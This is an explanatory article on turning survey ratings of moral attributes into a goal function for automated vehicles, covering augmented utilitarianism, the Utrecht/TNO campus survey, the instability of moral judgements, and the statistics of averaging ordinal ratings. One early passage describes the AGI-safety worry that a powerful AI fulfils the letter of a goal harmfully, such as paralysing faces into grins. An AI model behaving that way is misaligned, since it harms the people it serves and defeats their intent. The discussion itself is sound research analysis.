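# Turning public ratings of moral attributes into an ethical goal function for automated vehicles, and the objections from social choice

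## The proposal and the terms it uses

An ethical goal function is an explicit formula that scores the actions open to an automated vehicle by their moral attributes, so that the vehicle can take the action with the best score. An automated vehicle is one that drives itself and needs no human to supervise or intervene. A moral attribute is a feature of an action or its outcome that people think matters morally, such as physical harm, legality, or the victim's own responsibility for the danger. Researchers at Utrecht University and at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, have worked on such functions since the late 2010s. They want members of the public to rate how relevant each attribute is to the vehicle's decision, and then to use a formula built from those ratings to rank the vehicle's possible actions. Reed Mobility (2023), a British firm that has taken up the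 idea, describes these functions as "a mathematical description of society's expectations".

Whether the answers are suitable for this use is partly a question for social choice theory, which studies how individual judgements can be combined into a group judgement. Several of its best-known results concern ways this can go wrong.

### Two manoeuvres and a score

Suppose a cyclist falls into the path of an automated car on a narrow street, and the car cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane and probably hit the cyclist at low speed, or brake and steer over the kerb onto a pavement that looks empty. Driving on the pavement is an offence in the United Kingdom, although the Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses a driver who does it to save life.

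*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) reviews the answers to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. The 178 respondents included car makers, police forces and private individuals. A majority thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the kerb as a last resort. A minority would never allow it, because children, elderly people or people with poor sight might not get out of the way. Reed and colleagues concluded that nobody can list in advance every situation that counts as an emergency, and that the car needs a goal function instead. With this function, the car simulates what would probably follow from each manoeuvre, scores each predicted course of events, and carries out the manoeuvre with the highest score.

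The simplest version of the formula appears in Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*:

U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, in this case what happens if the car takes a given manoeuvre. Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, such as how badly the cyclist is hurt or how serious an offence the car commits. The function uᵢ converts that level into a score, so that injuries and traffic offences can be compared on the same scale. The weight wᵢ sets how much that score counts relative to the others. Σ adds up the weighted scores, and U(x) is the total.

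With invented numbers, and scores running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the calculation for the cyclist looks like this:

| Attribute | Weight | Brake in lane | Mount the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Legality | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Damage to the car | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The car mounts the kerb. If the weights change to 0.4 for physical harm and 0.5 for legality, and everything else stays the same, the totals become 0.70 for the lane and 0.51 for the kerb. The car then stays in the lane and probably hits the cyclist.

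The table also treats each outcome as certain, but a parked van might hide a pedestrian on the pavement. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, TNO researchers writing mainly about military systems, mention handling such uncertainty by averaging over the possible outcomes or by judging each action by its worst possible outcome. With the same weights, a car that averages might mount the kerb where a car that uses the worst case stays in its lane.

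The function is meant for ordinary driving as well as emergencies. Elands and colleagues give the example of a car that weighs travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety on an ordinary trip. Reed and colleagues argue that limiting the function to exceptional cases would be difficult in practice, because someone would first have to define those cases.

### Why write the values down

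A neural network trained on enough driving could also choose between the lane and the kerb, without its developers having to state a weight for legality. The Utrecht and TNO researchers object to this approach. Gros (2024) gives the example of GAIA-1, a model with more than nine billion parameters that the software company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Anything such a model has learned about safety and convenience is spread across its parameters, where a regulator cannot read it. Engineers cannot easily remove the effect of a bad example once the model has learned from it, and after a crash the manufacturer may have no reasons to give a court. Reed and colleagues add that crashes are rare, so training data contain few of the situations in which the values matter most.

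These descriptions of learned systems date from 2021 and 2024, and their claims about what networks cannot learn are the most likely to be out of date. The argument from accountability depends less on those claims. Elands and colleagues want to separate the "what" from the "how", so that the goal function sets what the system should achieve and the rest of the software works out how to achieve it. A legislature could then change a weight without anyone redesigning the car, and outsiders could inspect the change. Even a network that drove superbly would not necessarily have a weight that a legislature could change.

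Gros intends the goal function for hybrid AI, which combines learned models with explicit ones. Neural networks process the camera, radar and laser data, recognise objects and predict how they will move. A symbolic layer, made of models and rules that people can read, plans the path and holds the goal function. Gros concedes that symbolic systems are poor at classifying images and that encoding expert knowledge by hand is slow and expensive, which is why the design also uses networks. The symbolic layer therefore depends on the networks. If they fail to recognise a cyclist, it cannot account for harm to that cyclist, however heavily the goal function weights physical harm.

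### Augmented utilitarianism

Augmented utilitarianism is the framework meant to provide the attributes and weights that an explicit function needs. Aliman and Kester (2019) introduced it in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* out of concern about powerful AI systems, rather than cars, that fulfil the letter of a goal in a way nobody wanted. In an example they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. They think a better-defined goal would not solve the problem, since a system told to make all people flourish might still kill everyone. They attribute the problem to scoring end states from a detached viewpoint, which leaves out what the people who set the goal think of how it is reached.

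Classical utilitarianism, which judges an action by the happiness it produces, scores outcomes this way. Augmented utilitarianism instead scores a whole transition, from a starting state through an action to a resulting state, as a particular person judges it. Aliman and Kester contrast this with virtue ethics, which focuses on the agent, duty-based ethics, which focuses on the action, and consequentialism, which focuses on the outcome. Their framework includes all three and adds the "experiencer", the member of society who judges the event by living through a simulation of it, in imagination or in virtual reality. In the example of the car on the narrow street, a snapshot taken afterwards might not show that the car had driven over the pavement, so the x in the formula has to include the manoeuvre as well as its result.

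The proposal takes its psychology from the theory of dyadic morality, by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), the theory holds that people judge acts by a rough mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient, meaning the one acted upon. The more clearly someone perceives that pattern, the more immoral the act seems. Broken norms and negative feelings also contribute, and culture shapes what a person perceives as harm, so people who share the template can still reach different verdicts. Aliman and Kester cite a study in which how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful. This evidence about human judgment doesn't settle what a car should take into account.

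Gros and colleagues use the template to sort their attributes. They assign physical harm, psychological harm and moral responsibility to the patient, legality to the action, and arrival time and vehicle damage to the agent, which is the car. Much of the list comes from biomedical ethics, which has long dealt with rationing scarce treatment, including "fair innings", the idea that everyone has a claim to a certain span of life. A car is an odd thing to treat as an intentional agent, though. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) itself cites studies in which people's judgements of artificial agents varied with the intentions they attributed to those agents.

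Aliman and Kester describe the framework as non-normative. A normative theory sets out what people ought to do, while a descriptive one records how they actually judge, and *Moral programming* places augmented utilitarianism on the descriptive side, "not to be confused with normative utilitarianism". Their 2019 wording is more conditional, saying that the framework helps identify what a society should want an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility. In Gros and colleagues' version, the experiencers fill in the normative part, and a "moral authority", typically a legislature or other governing body, appoints them. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) introduces augmented utilitarianism as one of several "normative frameworks" but calls it non-normative a few pages later. This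 inconsistency reflects a real issue, because using the function to control a car goes beyond description and somebody has to decide that the recorded judgements should steer it.

### From a rating to a manoeuvre

The public contributes to the scheme through relevance ratings. A respondent reads a traffic scenario and rates how relevant each attribute is to the decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). This is a Likert scale, a set of ordered answer categories. In the 2025 survey by Gros and colleagues, 100 people gave these ratings.

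Ratings on such a scale may be ordinal or interval. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but the margin could be a second or a minute. On an interval scale, the differences between values can also be compared. In degrees Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 15 equals the rise from 20 to 25. If relevance ratings are like finishing places, the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, and it is not obvious what an average rating means.

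In outline, the route from rating to manoeuvre runs as follows:

1. Researchers draw up a list of attributes. Respondents rate the relevance of each one in a set of scenarios and add any they think are missing.
2. Researchers average the ratings for each attribute across respondents.
3. Researchers set the weights, from these averages or from other data.
4. The formula combines the attributes of each predicted outcome into one score.
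5. The vehicle performs the manoeuvre with the best score.
6. Regulators and the public review the results, and the attributes and weights change accordingly. The researchers call this a socio-technological feedback loop.

The Utrecht and TNO researchers estimated the weights from a discrete choice experiment rather than directly from the average ratings. In such an experiment, people choose between described options and researchers infer the weights from the choices. Gros and colleagues explain that the earlier ratings had shown whether people think an attribute matters, and that the later study had to find out how much it matters relative to others. They also put a comparison of physical harm before the weighted sum, so the function has two stages. Gros's doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), sets out the same route from attributes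 to choices to function. The ratings still influence the function considerably. Five of the six attributes in the choice experiment were included because earlier respondents had rated them highly, and the rating survey treats differences between average ratings as a sign that the weights may need to differ too.

### Combining attributes and combining people

Two separate operations in this chain go by the name of combining. Harm, legality and damage to the car have to become one score within a single judgement, and the judgements of many people have to become one function for the vehicle. A formula in Aliman and Kester's *Requisite Variety* paper contains both:

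U_total = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ · fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is a cluster of related measurable parameters, roughly an attribute. The function fᵢⁿ is person n's way of turning it into a score, which may be a straight line or a curve, and wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n gives it. (The raised n labels the person and is not a power.) Each person's weights add up to 1. The inner sum runs over attributes and the outer sum over people. Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to a vote that each person spreads over the attributes. They argue that people then don't need to agree on weights, only on the list of parameters, the method of aggregation and a measure of whether the result is good, though these still require a lot of agreement.

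Suppose the two sets of weights in the cyclist example belong to Anna and Bram. Anna's weights favour the kerb by 0.09 and Bram's favour the lane by 0.19. Adding their totals gives 1.26 for the lane and 1.16 for the kerb, so the car stays in its lane. Averaging their weights first leads to the same choice, because both use the same scores for each attribute. With one vote each, they would have tied. The lane wins on the sum because Bram's margin is larger, which assumes that a point on his scale counts as much as a point on Anna's. This assumption is called interpersonal comparability. Using only each person's ranking avoids it, but then Arrow's theorem limits what any method of combining rankings of three or more options can achieve.

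The other operation can fail even when only one person is involved. Anna might reject the additive formula because she thinks no saving in repair costs should ever count against an injury. Even if Anna and Bram both accept the formula, they can still disagree about every weight in it.

The question is whether people's ratings of moral attributes can produce a function suitable for choosing a vehicle's manoeuvres and, if so, whether the vehicle should use it.

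## What the rating survey asked and how steady such answers are

The relevance ratings come from a survey of 100 people on a university campus. Gros and colleagues recruited them through posters, word of mouth and direct approaches, and paid each €10. Seventy-three were aged 18 to 24 and the rest 25 to 34. In augmented utilitarianism, these people were the experiencers, although the researchers rather than a legislature had chosen them.

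### Ten attributes and 22 scenarios

Respondents rated ten attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the pedestrian's moral responsibility, legality, fair innings, arrival time, preservation of the car (its repair costs), perceived vulnerability, social utility and a lottery. Someone in a wheelchair, for example, may seem more vulnerable than someone who can jump aside. Social utility is the value people attach to a person's role in society, such as a health worker's. With a lottery, the car would choose at random.

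The survey adapts some of its attributes from medicine by analogy. A doctor with one dose of a scarce drug may have to choose between a child and an adult, and an automated vehicle may have to make the same choice. The cost and risk of a treatment correspond to the car's delay and repair bill, and a patient whose smoking caused the illness corresponds to a pedestrian who crosses without looking. Gros and colleagues knew that fair innings, social utility and lotteries are controversial, and included them so that respondents could reject them.

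Gros and colleagues distinguish an attribute from the concrete features that bring it into play, such as age. In the Moral Machine experiment, a large online study in which people chose whom an automated car should spare, participants tended to favour children. We can't tell from their choices whether they did so because they thought a child was less able to get out of the way or because a child had had less of a life so far. Gros and colleagues wanted to know the reason, so they included the feature in the scenario and asked people to rate the attributes it brings into play.

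The rating survey used eleven features: family status, gender, being a child, being elderly, disability, profession, the legality of the car's action, a lottery, the pedestrian's responsibility, the car's preservation and delay. Each feature had one critical and one non-critical scenario. In the critical scenario about profession, an empty car approaches a crossing where a supermarket cashier and a lawyer, who look alike, are walking. "The AV tries to stop, however, the brakes are not responsive", and the car has to choose a path. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) used the same eleven features and printed a non-critical example. An empty car drives down a narrow one-way road with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and only has to decide where on the road to drive and whether to slow down.

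Respondents rated every attribute in every scenario, including attributes the scenario was not about, so each person gave up to 220 ratings. They also explained their answers, which let the researchers check that respondents had understood the question.

### The ratings

The table gives the mean rating for each attribute, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between the two kinds of scenario.

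| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 (0.77) | 3.91 (1.40) | below 0.001 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 (1.01) | 2.81 (1.35) | below 0.001 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 (1.32) | 3.27 (1.36) | 0.141 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 (1.32) | 2.89 (1.35) | 0.282 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 (1.53) | 2.59 (1.59) | 0.028 |
| Legality | 2.42 (1.30) | 3.07 (1.37) | 0.001 |
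| Lottery | 2.39 (1.61) | 2.03 (1.48) | 0.071 |
| Preservation of the car | 2.01 (1.22) | 3.80 (1.21) | below 0.001 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 (1.23) | 2.37 (1.29) | 0.029 |
| Social utility | 1.86 (1.22) | 1.63 (1.05) | 0.219 |

When lives were at stake, physical harm ranked first by a wide margin and the car's preservation ranked eighth. In ordinary driving, preservation rose to second, just behind physical harm, and legality rose from sixth to fourth. Gros and colleagues treat four differences as significant (the two kinds of harm, legality and preservation) and suggest that the weights in the goal function may have to change with the situation. The Mann–Whitney test they used assumes two separate groups, but the same people rated both kinds of scenario. This mistake usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the four large ones are probably real.

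Social utility came last in both columns, whereas social status ranked fifth in the Moral Machine experiment. Gros and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the discrepancy: their students were more progressive than the Moral Machine's participants, Europeans and North Americans differ, and a forced choice between two victims pushes people to use any difference they can find. A rating scale lets respondents say that the difference between a lawyer and a cashier is irrelevant.

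Some of the averages conceal strong disagreement. If people had picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, the standard deviation would have been about 1.41. Fair innings and the lottery exceed this in both columns, so many respondents must have chosen the ends of the scale. A mean of 3.08 for fair innings in critical scenarios suggests moderate relevance, but many of the people behind it thought it highly relevant or not relevant at all. (Whether anyone may average such ratings in the first place is a separate problem.)

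### Scoring by the highest average

Gros and colleagues scored each attribute by averaging its ratings within each scenario and then taking the highest of those averages across the scenarios that bear on the attribute. For example, if social utility averages 1.2 in the scenario about gender, 1.4 in the one about family status and 1.9 in the one about profession, its score is 1.9. They chose this rule because they wanted to know whether an attribute is ever relevant. The rule suits that purpose, since an average over all scenarios could hide an attribute that matters a great deal in one rare situation.

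The score overstates how much an attribute matters in general, and does so more for some attributes than for others. Moral responsibility has one critical scenario and one non-critical scenario, while physical harm bears on all eleven of each and so has eleven chances to get a high average.

The later paper by Gros and colleagues shows the size of this effect in ratings from 103 people who saw the scenarios as drawings. These were probably mostly the same respondents, since both groups include 73 people aged 18 to 24 and several means agree to the second decimal. Physical harm averaged 3.58 across all the non-critical scenarios, compared with 3.91 under the highest-average rule. Preservation of the car, which concerns repair costs, has only one non-critical scenario, so it stayed at about 3.8. Physical harm therefore ranks first in non-critical scenarios under the highest-average rule, but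 preservation of the car ranks first when all the scenarios are averaged. Perceived vulnerability scored about 3.5 in critical scenarios, but averaged only 2.59 where one pedestrian was elderly and 2.04 where the pedestrians differed in gender.

A legislator who read the vulnerability score as a general level of public concern would therefore overestimate that concern. The rule also makes critical and non-critical driving harder to compare, because an attribute's highest average may come from different features in the two columns.

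### What was missing and what the legislator must decide

At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether the ten attributes completely defined the car's decision-making, and respondents split 51 to 49. The most common complaint was that the list ignored the surroundings, such as whether a crash would happen in a city centre or on an empty country road. Gros and colleagues therefore added environmental harm, which covers damage to nature, animals and property, such as a statue destroyed by the car. They also added energy efficiency, which some respondents had proposed and which has no counterpart in medicine. The published results include no ratings for either addition.

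Few people suggested these additions. Among the 103 who saw drawings, 51 found the list incomplete, but only eight of them proposed a relevant new attribute. Sixteen offered variations on attributes already in the list, and fourteen couldn't identify what was missing. The nearly even split over whether the list was complete may partly reflect a general unease about reducing such decisions to a list.

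Gros and colleagues decline to conclude that any attribute should be kept or dropped. They were testing a method, a low-scoring attribute might still be relevant, and their sample of students and university staff may be biased. Above all, they think the choice belongs to the legislator and that they lack the legitimacy to make it. The survey also provides no cut-off, so a legislator would receive ten scores with no indication of how low a score must be to justify dropping an attribute.

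Arrival time shows why a cut-off would be awkward. It had one of the lowest scores, and respondents argued that safety should always come before punctuality. The researchers still want to keep it, both as the car's goal and as something to trade off against safety, because people who didn't care about time could walk. The argument is sensible, but it comes from the researchers and overrides what most respondents told them.

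Gros and colleagues judged their method a success because the ratings differed between attributes, about 80 per cent of answers described the scenarios as relevant or possibly relevant, and respondents could add attributes of their own. Ratings could meet all these criteria and still change if the survey were repeated a week later or with different pictures.

### Drawings and animations

Gros and colleagues tested the effect of different pictures by comparing the 103 people who saw black-and-white line drawings with 101 who saw colour animations of the same scenes. Both groups also read a text description, and no group had the text alone. The animations, made with the video-game software Unity, showed each scene from above the car and from behind the pedestrian. The researchers expected them to arouse more emotion and so make people more concerned about harm. They avoided virtual reality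 because they wanted people to judge as observers rather than as the driver or the pedestrian.

In critical scenarios the order of the attributes hardly changed. Arrival time and social utility swapped places at the bottom, and everything above them stayed where it was, although moral responsibility rose from 3.12 with drawings to 3.55 with animations. Ordinary driving was less stable. Preservation of the car fell from first place to sixth. In the non-critical scenario written for that attribute, the two groups even disagreed about which of two attributes mattered more:

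| Rating in the non-critical car-preservation scenario | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of the car | 3.81 | 3.11 |
| Physical harm | 2.66 | 3.38 |

Perhaps the animation made it easier to imagine someone getting hurt. Whatever the reason, a goal function based on the first group's priorities would do more to prevent vehicle damage than one based on the second group's.

Seven of the twenty comparisons between formats were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. The researchers read the pattern as a move towards minimising harm. Most of the changes fit that reading, since ratings rose for physical harm and vulnerability and fell for repair costs. But ratings for social utility also rose, and sparing the lawyer instead of the cashier doesn't obviously reduce the total harm. Ratings for fair innings did not rise, although the researchers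 had expected them to.

The design cannot show that the animations caused these differences. The researchers studied the two groups about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random, so the two years' students may already have held different views. The animations also added colour, movement, depth and background detail together, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. Even if the format was not responsible, the answers would still seem unsteady, because two similar groups of students gave different priorities for ordinary driving.

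The animations had some advantages over the drawings. People who saw animations called 75 per cent of the scenarios relevant, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw drawings, and 65 of the 101 thought the list of attributes complete, compared with 52 of the 103 in the drawings group. Eight people in each group proposed a relevant new attribute. The animations group recognised non-critical scenarios as non-critical only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the drawings group. If the weights are to depend on whether a situation is critical, the public's judgement will not reliably identify which situations are.

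### Asking the same people again

Gros and colleagues asked each respondent once. Survey researchers have long known that a single answer may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this work to the human ratings that companies use to train language models. They cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked about some political issues months apart gave almost random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to persist over time, survive a change of wording, predict the person's behavior and fit their related attitudes.

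*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) provides the evidence on persistence closest to the campus survey, because it also used a rating scale. Participants rated actions in six dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car that would otherwise kill five people, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later, they answered the same questions with the characters' names changed. In all, 288 people gave usable answers both times.

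Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.9 points. Fourteen per cent crossed the midpoint, from approval to disapproval or the reverse. These reversals were least common (8 per cent) in the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, and most common (20 per cent) in the case of a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers towards one. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings could be predicted exactly from the first.

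A five-point scale leaves less room for small shifts, and rating an attribute's relevance is a different task from judging an act. Still, the instability doesn't seem limited to dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar correlations in earlier studies of general moral questionnaires. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with questionnaire items directly and reached the same conclusion. Rehren also tested whether people changed their answers because they had found better reasons. If so, the new answers should have lasted into a third round, and open-minded people should have changed more often. The results gave this explanation little support.

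Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated choices rather than ratings. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices recurred in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

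For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often each participant made their own most frequent choice. On pairs where almost everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, participants did so at least 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs in the second study, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Carelessness was probably not the main cause, because participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

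Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and checked how often the models agreed about which patient should get the kidney. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Models of different people agreed about 74 per cent of the time, so participants were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with each other. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models of an artificial participant that followed fixed rules agreed only about 88 per cent of the time.

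The samples were small, but a larger study found much the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated kidney choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split between the patients. Some people relied more and more on a single feature as the sessions went on. The choices alone don't show why. Keswani and colleagues point out that it could be fatigue, which a designer should ignore, or a view that people worked out as they went along, which a designer should respect.

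This pattern is inconvenient for a goal function because the difficult cases determine the weights. With almost any weights, the car will brake for a child rather than save two seconds. In the case of the cyclist in the narrow street, the car mounts the kerb if physical harm has a weight of 0.6 and legality 0.3. If weight moves from harm to legality and everything else stays the same, the car stays in its lane once the weight for harm drops below about 0.54. People's answers to cases near such a boundary would have to determine the weight that precisely, but people waver on those cases.

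Defenders of the scheme can reply that the vehicle would use averages, in which individuals' random wavering largely cancels out. This reply works for large differences between ratings. With about 100 respondents and a standard deviation of 1.3, the margin of error on a mean rating is about a quarter of a point either way, which already includes people's day-to-day wavering. The mean of 4.61 for physical harm is therefore clearly above the 2.42 for legality. But legality and the lottery are only 0.03 apart in critical scenarios, which is too close to rank them.

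Averaging cancels out people's wavering only if they waver equally in all directions. If a picture or a wording biases everyone the same way, adding more raters won't remove the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such bias in two collections of ratings of language models' answers. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this shift may reflect the loss of the removed raters' opinions rather than error. Still, averaging doesn't guarantee accurate ratings, and for relevance ratings the difference between drawings and animations is a bigger worry than individuals who answer 3 one week and 4 the next.

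Repeating the questions would not catch every problem because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, two people can each answer consistently but understand the question differently. One respondent might always take "psychological harm" to mean the victim's trauma, and another the grief of the victim's family. The explanations that Gros and colleagues collected are a better check for such differences.

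Some evidence also suggests that people overstate how many things they consider. At the end of their study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced their decisions, and compared the answers with the influence inferred from their choices. The gap was largest among people with the most stable choices, who relied on very few features but reported that more of them mattered. The difference between groups was at the edge of statistical significance and disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them. If respondents to the campus survey had the same tendency, they may have given middling relevance ratings to attributes that would hardly affect their choices.

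### Approving of a car and buying it

Well before the Utrecht survey, researchers had asked whether people's stated views about automated vehicles predict their behaviour. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one.

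Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with a relative or another companion and to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more lives and 50 for one that would protect them. Even people who imagined a family member beside them tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. In another survey, participants divided 100 points between algorithms. They gave the one that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

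These answers are compatible, since someone can sincerely believe that all cars should minimise deaths and still prefer to own one that doesn't, just as people can support a tax and hope to avoid paying it. Regulation is the usual remedy, but participants mostly opposed it. When the researchers asked 393 people how likely they were to buy a car under a rule that required such sacrifices, the median likelihood was 21, compared with 59 without the rule. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the rule could lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. They also warned that the public debate had only just begun and that these attitudes might not last. The purchase figures are also hypothetical, since nobody in the surveys bought a car.

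The campus survey could not have detected this gap, because the Utrecht and TNO researchers asked what the car should do and sought an observer's judgement free of self-interest. The car is empty in the scenarios they print, so respondents weighed a pedestrian's injury against a repair bill and never against injury to themselves.

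## What averaging ordinal ratings assumes

Respondents in the campus survey chose among five ordered categories, and Gros and colleagues averaged their answers as numbers from 1 to 5. If one person moves from 1 to 2 and another from 5 to 4, the average stays the same. Reading the average as a level of public concern therefore assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same change in concern as the step from 4 to 5.

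*Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) states the assumption precisely for the common practice of averaging one person's answers to several questions. In its model, each person has a position on a continuous underlying scale, which thresholds divide into the answer categories. The average of the numbered answers matches the model's estimate of the person's position if the thresholds lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and all the questions relate to the scale in the same way. With these thresholds, someone at 3.4 answers 3 and someone at 3.6 answers 4.

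### Changing the codes

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that a statistic suits a scale only if it keeps its meaning under every change of numbers that the scale allows. An ordinal scale, such as the mineral hardness scale, allows any change that keeps the order. A conclusion drawn from ordinal data should therefore hold after any such recoding.

Three respondents are enough to make an average fail. Suppose they rate two attributes, X and Y, and a researcher then changes the code for the top category from 5 to 8:

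| Attribute | Answers | Mean with top category coded 5 | Mean with top category coded 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Y | 1, 2, 5 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

Y overtakes X although nobody changed an answer. (The medians, or middle answers, stay at 3 and 2.)

Writing the difference between the means step by step shows when this can happen:

mean of X − mean of Y = Σₖ gₖ · (Sₖ(X) − Sₖ(Y))

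Here gₖ is the size of the step from category k to the next one up, and Sₖ is the share of respondents who answered above category k. All three respondents rated X above categories 1 and 2, and none rated it higher than category 3. Two rated Y above category 1, and one of them also rated it above categories 2, 3 and 4. X's average minus Y's is therefore (g₁ + 2g₂ − g₃ − g₄)/3. If every step is 1, X's average is higher by 1/3. If the top step is 4 and the others stay at 1, Y's average is higher by 2/3.

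No recoding can reverse the order of two attributes if one has at least as large a share of answers above every category as the other, and a larger share above at least one. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If the answers for Y had been 1, 2 and 3, for example, no term in the sum would have favoured Y, whatever the size of the steps.

### Close scores in the survey

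In critical scenarios, moral responsibility had a mean rating of 3.11 (standard deviation 1.32) and fair innings had a mean of 3.08 (standard deviation 1.53). Squaring the codes 1 to 5 gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which keeps the categories in the same order. The new means can be calculated from the published figures, because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. They are 11.41 for moral responsibility and 11.83 for fair innings, so fair innings now ranks higher.

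The published figures therefore show that neither attribute dominates the other, and that their order depends on the coding. Legality and the lottery, at 2.42 and 2.39, also switch order when the codes are squared. Preservation of the car and arrival time, at 2.01 and 1.99, keep their order, but another recoding might reverse it. Means and standard deviations can't rule that out. Doing so would require the number of respondents who chose each category, which is only five numbers per attribute.

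A larger survey would reduce the sampling error that already makes such pairs too close to rank, but it would not measure the distances between points on the rating scale.

The survey's comparison of critical and non-critical driving depends less on the coding. Gros and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which works with the ranks of the answers, so recoding leaves its p-values unchanged. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the usual choice when the same people answer twice, would again assume equal steps between answers. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that it subtracts one answer from the other before ranking the differences.

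### Whether the test is too strict

Stevens advised caution in averaging ordinal data, because the means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. But he thought a ban would "probably serve no good purpose", since psychologists often got fruitful results from such means. Textbooks later turned his classification into firm rules about which statistics a researcher may use.

*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) collects the objections to those rules. The best known is a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling first-year students unusually low football shirt numbers. A statistician tests the accusation by averaging the numbers, even though they are only labels, because the arithmetic works the same wherever the numbers came from. Lord's point was that the right statistic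 depends on the question. His story doesn't justify averaging relevance ratings, though, because its question is about the numbers themselves, while a legislator who reads the ratings wants to know about the concern they are meant to measure.

The statistician John Tukey's objection fits the survey better. He argued that all knowledge rests on some approximation, and that a scale with nearly equal steps should not be treated as only an ordering. Velleman and Wilkinson add that statistics forbidden for a given type of scale have repeatedly proved useful in science and in decisions. On this view, the important question is how unequal the steps are, which people can investigate.

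Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces the dispute to two views of what measurement is for. If numbers should represent relations in the world, Stevens's test applies. If they should only predict something, a researcher can average them whenever the average predicts well. Defenders of the ratings could take the second view, but they would need an outcome to predict, such as whether people accept what a vehicle does, and the campus survey recorded none. The researchers also want the function to explain a vehicle's choices to the public, which is closer to representing people's concerns than to predicting their reactions.

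### Errors from averages, and models that avoid them

Averages can mislead even when the thresholds are evenly spaced. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that such models can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversed effects. One cause is that a scale has ends, so people whose concern lies far above the top threshold still answer 5.

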